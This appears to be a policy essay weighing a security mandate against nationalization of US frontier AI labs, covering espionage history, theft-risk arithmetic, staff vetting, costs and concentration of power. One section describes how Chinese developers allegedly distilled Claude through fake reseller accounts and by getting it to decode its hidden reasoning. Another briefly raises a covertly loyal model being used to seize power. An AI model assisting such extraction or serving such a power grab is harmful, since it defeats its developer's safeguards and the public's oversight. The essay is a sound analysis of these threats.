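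Two-factor login would have kept the second hacker from returning. Federal agencies had long been required to use it, but OPM did not adopt it for remote logins until early 2015. The House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) concluded that the theft was preventable and that OPM's leaders had failed to act on repeated recommendations from their inspector general. A regulator could have fined a private company for the same failures.

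The files contained details of people's debts, drug use and mental health, which could help a foreign service choose whom to blackmail. They may also have exposed American spies, because the CIA did its own background checks, so a supposed diplomat in Beijing whose name was missing from the OPM files might well work for the CIA. The agency withdrew several officers from the embassy. An intelligence source asked Krebs a more worrying question, whether the hackers could also have altered the records to grant clearances to their own agents, and Krebs never heard a good answer.

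OPM was a personnel office without the security of a weapons laboratory, so its failure is weak evidence about how a government would protect its most valuable AI model. It is better evidence about the risks of vetting, because clearing thousands of AI researchers would add their personal secrets to a government database, whether they worked for a company or the state.

### Aircraft designs on company computers

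Su Bin, who owned a small aviation firm, helped two hackers from the Chinese military steal files from American defence contractors between 2008 and 2014. One hacker sent Su lists of the folders on a company's network. Su marked the files worth taking, translated some of them and helped write reports for the general staff in Beijing, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors’ Systems*. A judge sentenced Su to 46 months in prison.

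The group took about 630,000 of Boeing's files on the C-17, a large military transport aircraft. They had access to the company's network for three years before anyone discovered them, according to an excerpt from Jim Sciutto's book *Shadow War* on OODA Loop. The files came to 65 gigabytes, which RAND's suggested SL4 limit on outgoing data for a one-terabyte model would let out in about 16 months. A limit that protects weights could therefore still allow a serious loss of documents.

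Nextgov's *Chinese man accused of nicking data on C-17 U.S. military cargo plane* (2014) reported no evidence that the stolen C-17 data included classified information. Still, Kidwell, an Air Force historian, writes in *Cyber espionage for the Chinese government* that the files together allowed China to copy many of the aircraft's components and save time and money on research.

Su's group also took files on the F-22 and F-35 fighters. An earlier loss of F-35 data may have been much larger. Shalal (2015), in *Pentagon says classified data on U.S. F-35 jet fighter program remains secure*, reported that documents from Edward Snowden put that loss at "many terabytes". The Pentagon replied that the documents described a known 2010 incident in which only unclassified data had leaked.

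Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's head of purchasing, made the same distinction at a U.S. Senate hearing in June 2013. He was "reasonably confident" that contractors were protecting classified information on the F-35 well, but "not at all confident" about the unclassified information, some of which spies were stealing at the time. The thefts mainly helped rivals design their own aircraft faster and more cheaply. Breaking Defense (2013) described the classified data as secure "so far, we think".

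### Rules seem to matter more than owners

The aircraft cases are poor evidence against a strict mandate, because the stolen files were not covered by one. National industrial security rules already applied to contractors' classified work, but contractors did not have to follow NIST's standard for sensitive unclassified data until 2017, after these thefts. The same companies apparently kept their classified designs secret while losing unclassified ones in bulk.

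A similar pattern appeared under state ownership at the CIA. Its main office network had user monitoring and other safeguards, while the separate network that Schulte stole from did not. In both cases, one owner protected some information much better than the rest, and the known loss came from the part with weaker rules.

This evidence gives only limited support to a mandate. Pentagon officials had a reason to play down the F-35 thefts, and any undetected copying of classified designs would not appear in the record. Contractors also gave up convenience to protect classified work, which a lab selling AI to the public may be less able to do. Still, the pattern is a reason to consider which safeguards cover a model before considering who owns it.

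### State sites with private staff

Few of these programmes were purely public or private. The best-known theft from a state programme took place at Los Alamos, which a contractor, the University of California, managed even during the war, while the Army controlled security. Fuchs, the most damaging of the known spies there, was part of the British contingent.

Snowden took NSA documents in 2013 while working for a private company, Booz Allen Hamilton, at an agency site in Hawaii. The state owned the building, the network and the secrets, and had given him his security clearance. Schulte did similar damage as a CIA employee, so private employment does not explain both cases.

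The breach at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) also involved both government and contractors. The attackers used a login stolen from one OPM contractor, and staff from another, SRA, helped run the agency's security operations. The stolen personnel records were in an Interior Department data centre, according to the House Oversight Committee.

A nationalized lab would almost certainly need contractors to build its data centres, maintain its chips and perhaps do much of its research. Nationalization would put the state in charge, but it would not reduce the number of outside firms whose staff or passwords a spy could use.

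### Why nobody can compute the two success rates

No one can use this record to estimate p(m) and p(s), the risks of theft under a mandate and under state ownership, because the famous cases leave out the most successful defences and thefts. A programme that kept its secrets may still be secret, and thieves have no reason to announce a successful operation. Schulte's theft became known because WikiLeaks wanted publicity.

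The targets also differ in value. The Soviet Union put enormous effort into the atomic bomb, while a transport aircraft was one of many things China wanted. A contractor might look more secure than a state programme simply because foreign intelligence services had not tried as hard to steal from it.

There is also no count of how many state programmes and contractors held comparable secrets, so their theft rates cannot be calculated. Suppose that spies stole secrets from four state programmes and two contractors. If 40 state programmes and 200 contractors held comparable secrets, the theft rates would be 10 per cent and 1 per cent. If the totals were 400 and 20, the rates would be reversed.

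State ownership does not by itself keep out a determined rival, since Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project, the American programme that most resembles a national AI project. That single wartime case does not show that a modern project would do as badly, because monitoring and encryption have improved a great deal. But anyone who puts p(s) below 10 per cent is predicting that a new project would do much better than its closest precedent, and should explain how.

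### Is one project easier to guard than five labs?

The argument that a single project gives spies fewer targets does not need the state to be better at security. Suppose that each of five labs holds an equally valuable model and has an 85 per cent chance of keeping it safe over some period. If the labs' chances are independent, the chance that all five succeed is:

0.85⁵ ≈ 44%

Spies would then have a 56 per cent chance of getting at least one of the models, compared with 15 per cent for a single project as well protected as each lab. The last column below gives the protection every site would need to match that single project.

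| Sites with a top model | Chance that all hold out, at 85% each | Chance each site needs for 85% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 72% | 92% |
| 3 | 61% | 95% |
| 5 | 44% | 97% |

Five labs would each have to cut their risk from 15 per cent to about 3 per cent. This is a serious argument for concentration that supporters of a mandate have to answer.

#### Shared weaknesses

The calculation exaggerates the difference if the labs can fail together. They buy similar chips, and under a mandate they might use the same approved encryption devices and the same clearance system. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the attacker has a method that defeats all five. Each lab's total risk stays at 15 per cent if it has a further 5.6 per cent risk of its own when no such method exists. The chance that all five hold out is then:

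0.90 × 0.944⁵ ≈ 68%

If the whole 15 per cent came from shared weaknesses, five labs would be exactly as safe as one. Nobody knows how much of the real risk is shared. A flaw in a chip that all the labs use would affect every one of them, but a bribed employee usually gives access to only one lab.

The risk of bribery and blackmail also depends more on how many people can reach a model than on how many sites there are. Los Alamos was a single site and had at least four spies. If each of five labs had 50 custodians of its weights, and each custodian had an independent 1 per cent chance of being a spy, the chance of at least one spy among the 250 would be about 92 per cent. Moving all 250 into one government building would not change that figure, and each spy might then be able to reach the best model. Merging the labs would reduce the risk only if it cut the number of people with access.

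#### A richer target

A foreign service that now spreads its effort over five labs could put all of it into one national project. The project's chance of holding out would then probably fall below 85 per cent. It would have to fall below 44 per cent to be worse than the chance that five independent labs all hold out, and this effect alone seems unlikely to cause so large a drop. If the labs shared weaknesses as in the example above, a fall below 68 per cent would be enough. However, the government's best security testers and counter-intelligence officers are scarce, and they could guard one project more closely than five.

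A national project would also hold more secrets than any single lab. If five labs have equally good models, a thief needs to steal from only one, so the risk to weights depends heavily on the number of labs. Training methods are different, because each lab has some that the others lack. If each lab held a fifth of the country's valuable methods and had a 15 per cent risk of losing them, the expected loss would be 15 per cent of the total. One project holding all the methods at the same risk would have the same expected loss, but a single theft could take everything.

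Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord, who studied the Manhattan Project, was more pessimistic. Ord argued that even security as tight as Los Alamos's would let key ideas leak, and that rival teams would stay close behind.

#### Fewer sites without a takeover

A mandate could also reduce the number of targets. A regulator could license only two sites to hold models above a certain level of ability. In the simple calculation, that raises the chance that every site stays secure from 44 to 72 per cent. Labs without a licence could keep weaker models or rent space at an approved site, where separate enclaves would prevent one company's staff from reaching another's weights. The government might own such a site, as the Institute for Progress has proposed, without owning the companies that use it.

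Any lab that licensing excluded would strongly resist it, and an agency choosing two winners might face years of lawsuits. A government that owned all the labs could close sites by order. But its single project would also concentrate power, which may be more dangerous than some of the thefts it prevented.

A programme with a single owner can still be spread over many sites. The Manhattan Project had sites across the United States and relied on partners in Britain and Canada. Two British scientists at the Canadian reactor site, Allan Nunn May and Bruno Pontecorvo, also spied for the Soviet Union. A national AI project might likewise need several data centres to get enough electricity, and each military command that received a copy of the model would be another place to steal it from.

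## What would leak even if the weights were safe?

A lab could reach SL5 and have no files stolen, yet still lose much of its lead. A rival can pose as a customer and learn from the model's answers. It can also read published research, hire people who know the lab's methods, or discover those methods independently.

### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong "teacher" model, saves the answers and trains a "student" model to give similar ones. Labs routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. A rival that distils someone else's model can imitate some of its abilities, but still needs its own chips and base model.

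A teacher model's written reasoning is especially useful for training a student model, so Anthropic sends customers a coded reference in place of Claude's full reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI saved these references and got Claude to turn them back into text in new sessions.

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so Chinese labs use resellers called "transfer stations", which open accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that one such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Labs can also buy conversations that resellers have saved. Martindale considers this harder to stop than direct attacks (*US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, 2026).

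A limit on outgoing data does little against distillation, because text takes up little space. Anthropic first attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek. If each were 1,000 words long, a figure assumed for illustration, they would total about 0.9 gigabytes. A connection of 100 kilobits per second could send that in a day, though it would take years to send the weights.

Watching for heavy users catches only some campaigns. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million requests a day from about 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Moonshot's was much harder to spot. Over ten days, the company secretly passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day.

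### The warnings of 2026

The main official warning was *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which the NSA, CISA and FBI published in September. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu) of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They thought the Chinese government probably knew. They called distillation the core of these companies' strategy, and said DeepSeek's famous $5.6 million training cost was misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data.

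The agencies' advisory looks careless in listing GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in January 2025, months before either American model, so DeepSeek could have used them only for later versions.

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | When |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July 2026 |
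| Moonshot | More than 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Disclosed in February 2026 |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu | More than 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |

Nobody outside the company has verified counts of this kind, as the think tank SCSP pointed out about Anthropic's earlier disclosures in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. The totals also include requests that Chinese companies relayed for their customers, which may not all have become training data. OpenAI similarly complained to the House in February that DeepSeek kept trying to distil its models, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026).

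In November the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation. They concluded that much of China's apparent progress rested on abilities extracted from American models, and that American firms were helping to supply training data for Chinese models.

### How much distillation explains

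China's commerce ministry said the September accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). In June, after Anthropic accused Alibaba, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime had told the state-run Global Times that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" and that the whole industry uses distillation (Chen and Zhang, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026).

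That last point is true, but it does not answer the charge of fraud. The ministry's flat denial is also hard to reconcile with published Chinese research. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes papers on distilling the reasoning of frontier models, including some on how to avoid detection. Researchers linked to the Chinese military and defence industry wrote much of this research. The papers show interest and skill, but they do not prove that any particular company ran a campaign.

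Some American companies also objected to the official position. In a letter published in July and co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, Nvidia's chief executive asked policymakers not to confuse a normal research method with unauthorized data collection. Nvidia has an interest in selling chips to as many AI developers as possible. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has used their campaigns to argue for export controls on chips.

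Several specialists accept that Chinese labs distil American models but doubt that this explains most of their progress. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that data from frontier models is a very good way to start a model reasoning, but far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, credits R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning. He expects that ending distillation attacks would slow China's progress but not stop it.

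Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* judged that DeepSeek's use of Claude, as Anthropic first reported it, was too small to make any real difference to its V4 model. Moonshot's and MiniMax's use was much broader. The argument about DeepSeek has since weakened, because Anthropic's July count for DeepSeek is about 80 times the first one. Anthropic also found in its own experiments that a student model could improve significantly with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

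Chinese labs are unlikely to go to this much trouble for something useless, so distillation probably saves them significant time and money. But the public evidence does not show that it is the core of their strategy.

### How far behind the Chinese models are

The best Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and test them. Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. The gap in cybersecurity was larger, at six to seven months in October, according to the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

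The gap has narrowed unevenly. Using Epoch AI's index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, SCSP estimated that the Chinese frontier was about 26 points behind in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. In a later comparison, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 158.

The House chairmen wrote that Chinese models could no longer be assumed to be safely six months behind in cybersecurity. An American developer had reported that a new Zhipu model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release five months earlier. That five-month gap is close to Epoch AI's estimate. But anyone can download the Zhipu model, and the chairmen said removing its safeguards would take only a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

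### What a stolen model is worth

A small gap makes a public model less worth stealing. Suppose that a rival is *g* months behind the best public model, that the stolen model is *h* months ahead of the best public one, and that copying it takes *t* months. The theft then moves the rival forward by roughly:

g + h − t months

For a public model, *h* is zero. With a gap of three months, a thief gains three months if the copying is instant. Copying the example model over a 1 megabit per second connection takes 93 days, so the thief gains almost nothing.

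Now suppose that a lab keeps a model for its own use that is six months ahead of anything it sells (again an invented figure). The same slow theft would gain the thief six months, and an instant one would gain nine. The loss would be greater still if the model can automate AI research, because the thief could use it to speed up all later work. So D, which stood for the harm from a theft in the earlier test for a takeover, is much larger for a lab's best internal model than for the models it sells.

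Stopping distillation would probably make *g* larger. That would be good for the American lead, but it would also give foreign spies more reason to try to steal the weights.

Anthropic observed distillation attacks only on generally available models, and none on Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public cannot use. Restricting access therefore seems to protect against distillation, although Anthropic can report only the attempts it noticed. If a model never leaves the lab's closed network, attackers cannot pose as customers to query it, but an employee could still save its answers and try to smuggle them out.

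### Would a mandate or a takeover stop distillation?

A security mandate that covered only the weights would not address distillation. Congress could also require labs to check customers' identities, look for coordinated accounts and share what they find with other labs. The agencies have already recommended detection and sharing, and suggested that labs subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Customers would lose some privacy, and those wrongly suspected would get worse answers.

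A common rule would have a clear advantage over voluntary effort, because a distiller can go to whichever lab has the weakest protection. Anthropic reported that Zhipu gave up trying to distil Fable's cyber skills because of Fable's safeguards, then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American lab's best model, which Zhipu's staff thought were less well protected.

But no rule would stop distillation completely. Fedasiuk argued that a ban is unenforceable because anyone who can see a model's answers can turn them into training data. He would punish the fraud with sanctions instead. A Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin Global that neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation, which may be why the American companies have lobbied rather than sued.

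A state-owned lab that sold access would face the same fake accounts and the same trade in saved conversations. Its officials might check customers against intelligence files, but the government could also do that for a private lab. A state project that sold no access would stop outsiders from distilling its models, but it would lose the revenue, and the public would lose the use of those models. American businesses might then turn to Chinese models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reported that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, already use some.

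A regulator could instead bar a private lab from selling its most dangerous model and let it sell the others. Rivals would continue to distil those, but the country would lose less commercial use than under a state project that sold nothing.

### Methods that people carry

Aschenbrenner thought that algorithmic secrets would matter more than weights at first, and people can carry them out of any building. A researcher who changes jobs remembers which experiments worked and which failed. Trade-secret law protects an employer's specific secrets but not a worker's general skill, and the two are hard to separate when a valuable method fits into a few sentences. California, where several leading labs are based, refuses to enforce most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor.

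A mandate could require labs to tell employees only what they need to know for their jobs, and could restrict what staff with the most sensitive knowledge do after they leave. Limiting what employees know would mean fewer people could reveal a whole method, but it would also slow research, since new ideas often come from combining several people's work. The mandate would do little to stop a foreign researcher from going home and using what they knew there, because American courts would have trouble reaching them.

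A state owner could classify the methods, and former staff who revealed them would risk prison. A "born secret" law could impose the same duty of secrecy on employees of private labs. Neither measure could recover methods that people have already taken to other companies. Nationalization could even spread the methods it was supposed to protect, if the government shut foreign researchers out of the lab or if others left because they disliked the new employer.

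### Published research and independent discovery

Much of what a rival needs is already public. Google researchers published the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, in 2017. A mandate could require an official to review a lab's papers before publication, and a state owner could forbid them. Either way, universities and foreign companies would keep publishing, and American researchers outside the labs would have less to build on.

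A product can also reveal that something is possible. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which had similar abilities, and described its method publicly. Distilled data may have helped, as the American agencies allege, but o1 had already shown every other lab that the approach worked.

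Independent discovery is harder for a company with few chips, because it can run fewer experiments. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If the computing power needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would match one of its models after about 27 months:

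log₂(10) × 8 ≈ 27 months

This estimate is crude, partly because methods may now be improving faster and total spending is a poor guide to the cost of training one model. Still, the best Chinese models are only about three months behind. Distillation, stolen methods and China's own discoveries could all have helped keep the gap small, but nobody has worked out how much each contributed.

Neither regulating American labs nor nationalizing them can stop a Chinese lab from having a good idea. Export controls on chips can slow the testing and use of that idea, and they work the same way whoever owns the American labs.

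## What would each route cost in speed, staff and concentration of power?

Most of the SL5 design is the same whoever owns the lab, so much of its cost would arise under either a mandate or a takeover. C, the extra cost of a takeover in the earlier test, therefore excludes these shared costs.

### A slowdown that every lab shares

Strict security slows research, for example by ruling out interactive coding next to the weights. Aschenbrenner gave the example of a 10 per cent loss of speed. If only one lab accepted that loss, it would fall 1.2 months behind its competitors in a year. It could then lose many customers, because the lead can change hands within weeks or even days, according to jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier lab.

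If every American lab slowed by 10 per cent, none would fall behind another. A mandate would have this effect because it would apply to every lab, and a government takeover would have it because it would merge the labs.

The 10 per cent figure is hypothetical, and no lab seems to have published a measurement of how much high security slows its work. Some measures probably slow labs only a little, since labs have adopted them without a law. Constantin, citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had closed off parts of its offices with tents and turnstiles. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. These measures fall far short of SL5, which could slow a lab by much more than 10 per cent.

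Aschenbrenner also argued in *Situational Awareness* that delay would make the slowdown worse. He expected the government to demand extreme security eventually, and thought a lab that had tightened its security step by step would lose much less time than one that had to do everything at once. This is a good reason to start early under either route.

### Foreign labs under no such rule

An American mandate would not slow Chinese labs. Aschenbrenner argued that the country would still do better to keep 90 per cent of its speed as an advantage than to have everything stolen and keep no advantage. His comparison assumes the worst possible theft. If spies take only some of the labs' methods, the result depends on whether security slows American labs more than theft speeds up Chinese ones.

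Suppose security slows American labs by 10 per cent and stops all theft. If theft had been adding 15 per cent of the American rate of progress to China's, the American lead would grow by 0.6 months a year compared with doing nothing. If theft had been adding only 5 per cent, the lead would shrink by the same amount. If it had been adding nothing, an otherwise steady three-month lead would disappear in two and a half years.

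This arithmetic leaves out Aschenbrenner's main fear, the theft of a single model that can automate AI research. That theft could be worth more than years of small gains. The arithmetic also assumes that Chinese labs progress independently, but those that learn from American products would slow down somewhat too.

A takeover would change the speed of research in other ways. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) suggests that merging the labs could speed up American progress by combining their computing power. If five equal labs pooled their chips, they could train one model with five times as much computation. At the rate at which better methods reduced the computation needed from 2012 to 2023, this would be worth about a year and a half of progress:

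log₂(5) × 8 ≈ 19 months

That gain is much larger than the losses above, although it would come only once. But the chips are in different data centres, and the SL5 Task Force doubts that a lab can train one model across several sites at the highest level of security. So a secure national project might not be able to use all the chips together.

Forethought also expected a merged project to be more bureaucratic and less innovative. China might respond by merging its own labs or by trying to slow the Americans down, for example with a blockade of Taiwan. Forethought could not tell whether the American lead would grow or shrink.

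In jhallard's thought experiment, the government puts increasing pressure on a lab that resists it. Staff stop working late and spend more time on paperwork to protect themselves, and a model that the government orders takes twice as long as usual. Customers leave, and the lab loses the usage data it needs to improve its next model. The government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier. The scenario assumes an unwilling lab, so a merger that the researchers supported might go much better.

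### Who could still work there

The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026) has the most recent figures on researchers. It covers more than 10,000 authors at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, of whom 57 per cent took their first degree in China and 13 per cent in the United States. Among those working in the United States, the share with a Chinese first degree had risen by 4 percentage points since 2022. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* put the 2022 share at 38 per cent, so it is now about 42 per cent, up from 27 per cent in 2019.

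Eligibility for a clearance depends on citizenship, and a first degree is a poor guide to that because many of these researchers may have become Americans. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that non-citizens made up nearly half of the people earning AI-related doctorates in the United States. The labs do not publish the nationalities of their staff, but they are applying for more foreign workers. Business Today (2026) reported that Anthropic's certified applications for H-1B visas, which are for skilled workers, rose from 10 in the second quarter of fiscal 2025 to 59 in the same quarter of fiscal 2026, while OpenAI's rose from 20 to 63.

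A rule that admitted only citizens would therefore exclude many of the people who build frontier models. A mandate could avoid this by matching the checks to the job. Under Khawam and Schnabel's proposal, most employees would need little more than a check of their immigration status and of government watchlists. People who work with unreleased models would also face questions about foreign travel, contacts and business ties, and the few who can move weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the most thorough investigation. Chinese nationals would still be a hard case, because export rules can require a separate licence for each of them before they see controlled technology, and the rules for military technology normally forbid them access.

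A state-owned lab could use the same scheme. New Kerala (2026) reported that about 3,200 Chinese nationals received permission to work at the US national laboratories in fiscal 2024, although a group of senators objected. The citizens-only rule comes from classification rather than ownership. But a nationalized lab would probably classify more of its work and so lose more of its foreign staff.

Private ownership does not protect these employees from sudden government decisions. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered the company's own non-citizen employees, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it shut the models off for everyone. Cybersecurity executives and experts warned that the order could help America's adversaries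 more than it hurt them (ABC News, *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models*, 2026). The department withdrew the order on 30 June.

Only a week before the order, a presidential memorandum had directed agencies to help AI companies secure their best models, including by helping to vet staff. In August the White House promised to attract and keep "top-tier global talent" in fields critical to national security (Graham (2026), *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research*). By October, advocacy groups were calling foreign staff at AI companies a security threat (Casiano (2026), *Unvetted foreign workers at AI firms raise national security alarms, advocates warn*). Congress could make the rules for foreign researchers more stable by writing them into a mandate.

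Driving researchers away can also spread the knowledge that security is meant to protect. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) tracked 100 leading researchers who had earned their undergraduate degrees in China and were working at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had moved to Chinese ones. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, which develops Kimi. The paper names visa delays and suspicion of espionage among the pressures on Chinese researchers to leave.

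Government pay would be another problem. According to jhallard, an outstanding researcher may earn 50 times as much as a good one, and Meta has offered some people tens of millions of dollars. Ordinary federal salaries stop at roughly $200,000. The government could avoid that limit by hiring a contractor to run the lab, as it does at Los Alamos. Many of the most important researchers are also already so rich that they care more about the purpose of the work and how interesting it is than about pay. They might accept lower pay on a government project they believed in and leave one they disliked even if it paid more.

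### Who would pay

In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget. Ladish had worked on security at Anthropic but did not claim the estimate was well calibrated. At that share, a hypothetical lab that spends $30 billion a year would spend about $10 billion of it on SL5. There seems to be no comparable estimate for SL4.

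If the guess is right, the cost of security could slow American labs more than the inconvenience does. A lab that had to give up a third of its computing power to pay for security would need better methods to make up the difference. At the same historical rate as before, it would reach each new level of ability about five months late:

log₂(1.5) × 8 ≈ 4.7 months

The delay is longer than the current three-month lead over the best Chinese models. A lab could avoid some of it by raising more money or charging customers more, and Congress could subsidize secure buildings.

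Under a mandate without subsidies, the labs' investors and customers would pay for the required security. If the government took over the labs, taxpayers would pay for the same security and probably for the companies as well. The government would also take over the labs' contracts for computing power, some worth tens of billions of dollars. It would receive the labs' revenue, but only if it kept selling access to their models.

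A mandate would be hardest on smaller firms, because a secure building costs nearly as much for a small company as for a large one. Suppose meeting the standard costs at least $1 billion a year. That is 2 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but twice the revenue of one that earns $500 million. A high capability threshold would exempt most small firms, but it would also discourage them from building a model good enough to cross it. Unless they could rent space at an approved site, only a few very rich companies would be left to build frontier models. If the government merged the labs and reserved frontier training for the merged project, it would also exclude everyone else.

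### How long each route takes

A government can seize control of a lab much faster than it can secure one.

| Step | Mandate | Takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | An act of Congress, probably with time for labs to comply | An act of Congress, or an emergency order that the owners could fight in court |
| Written standard | Perhaps years, with the SL5 draft as a starting point | The government could apply its rules for classified systems at once, but would have to adapt them to AI |
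| Top Secret clearances | About eight months on average at present | The same |
| Buildings and chips | Years | The same |
| Merging the labs | Not needed | At least several months, probably longer |

The June order to Anthropic took effect the same day, which shows how quickly the executive can act without a new law. By contrast, the Pentagon took five years to finalize its certification programme for contractors, and most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage. But the order only stopped people from using two models, which is much easier than running a lab. jhallard estimated that the government could transfer an existing data centre from one company to another within weeks, while new chip orders would take months or years. A seized lab would therefore keep much the same defences until new ones were ready.

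A nationalized project might be easier to steal from at first. During a merger, administrators would have to connect networks, copy weights to new sites and give hundreds of people new access rights, while unhappy employees left. Schulte stole from the CIA while his managers were changing access rights. A mandate would disrupt a lab less, but foreign spies would know from a published deadline how long they had before the new defences were in place.

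The transition could decide which route is safer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab has a 2 per cent risk of theft each month now and a 0.5 per cent risk once its new defences work. A mandate takes 30 months to reach that point. A takeover takes only 24, but raises the risk to 3 per cent a month during the first year, while the labs merge. The chance that the model stays safe for four years is:

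Mandate: 0.98³⁰ × 0.995¹⁸ ≈ 50%

Takeover: 0.97¹² × 0.98¹² × 0.995²⁴ ≈ 48%

The takeover finishes six months earlier but is slightly less safe over the whole period. Even if it eventually reduced the monthly risk to 0.2 per cent, the chance of staying safe would rise only to about 52 per cent, because most of the danger comes before either route is complete. Both a regulator and a state owner should therefore start with limits on outgoing data, two-person approval and a duty to report suspicious events, because these need no new buildings.

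### Who would hold the power

Forethought's best guess was that a single Western project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate too much power. Competing labs have to sell access to good models or lose their customers, while a single project could keep its best models for itself and the government. Rival labs also employ many of the people who could recognize misconduct at a competitor. Without them, it would be easier to build a model secretly loyal to one leader, who might use it to seize permanent control of the country.

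The government could design a national project to limit these dangers. It might let many companies adapt and sell the project's models, or open the project's risk analyses to outsiders. Hastings-Woodhouse proposed a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to stop the project from training a new model. She also wanted a protected way for staff to object, and plans for dealing with an attempt by insiders to seize power. Forethought doubted that such safeguards would last, because a project that had become very powerful could ignore them.

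Forethought stressed that it was very uncertain, and thought the number of projects mattered less than whether either arrangement was done well or badly. It did not see why the government couldn't secure several labs, but said it had no special expertise in this. Its conclusion might change if one project could be secure and several could not.

The main reply is that private executives, whom voters cannot remove, would otherwise hold this power. The executives' power may grow as AI takes over more of the labs' own work. jhallard described a possible shift from a lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers to one that depends on 15 executives. Researchers can now resist a bad decision by threatening to leave, but this threat would lose its force if the lab no longer needed them. The same would be true in a government project, where the people at the top would also control the police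 and the army.

Ladish also worried about a government monopoly, but saw no way to reach SL5 without heavy government involvement, and favoured a partnership between the state and the companies. A mandate is one form of partnership. It leaves several companies in competition, each able to expose the others' failures, and adds a regulator who can inspect them all. But it does little to limit executives' power, since a lab can be very secure and still let its chief executive decide what its models are used for.

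A mandate would also give officials new ways to punish companies they dislike. In October, Anthropic warned investors that its public positions on AI policy could expose its staff to "targeted immigration or visa actions", according to Rahman's *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*. An official who could fail a lab's researchers in vetting or suspend its model training would have even more power over it. Congress could reduce the danger by requiring written reasons for such decisions and letting labs and employees appeal to a court, although some of the evidence would be secret.

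## Would a security mandate prevent nationalization or lead to it?

A mandate might meet the state's most urgent need, protection from foreign spies, and leave officials with little reason to nationalize the labs. It might instead lead to nationalization, if its clearances, inspectors and secure sites tied the labs so closely to the state that taking ownership would be a small further change.

### Why a mandate might prevent a takeover

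An essay in the Cairo Review predicts that the leading American labs will end up much like defence contractors. They would stay private, but some staff would hold security clearances, and the labs would report to the government and prioritize its orders in a crisis. The essay considers this more likely than state ownership because a takeover would start disputes over compensation, liability and the Constitution that nobody could settle quickly.

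The history of defence contracting supports this forecast. Boeing and Lockheed Martin have spent decades under the government's industrial security rules and are still private. But a lab with millions of other customers can refuse the Pentagon more easily than a company that depends on defence contracts.

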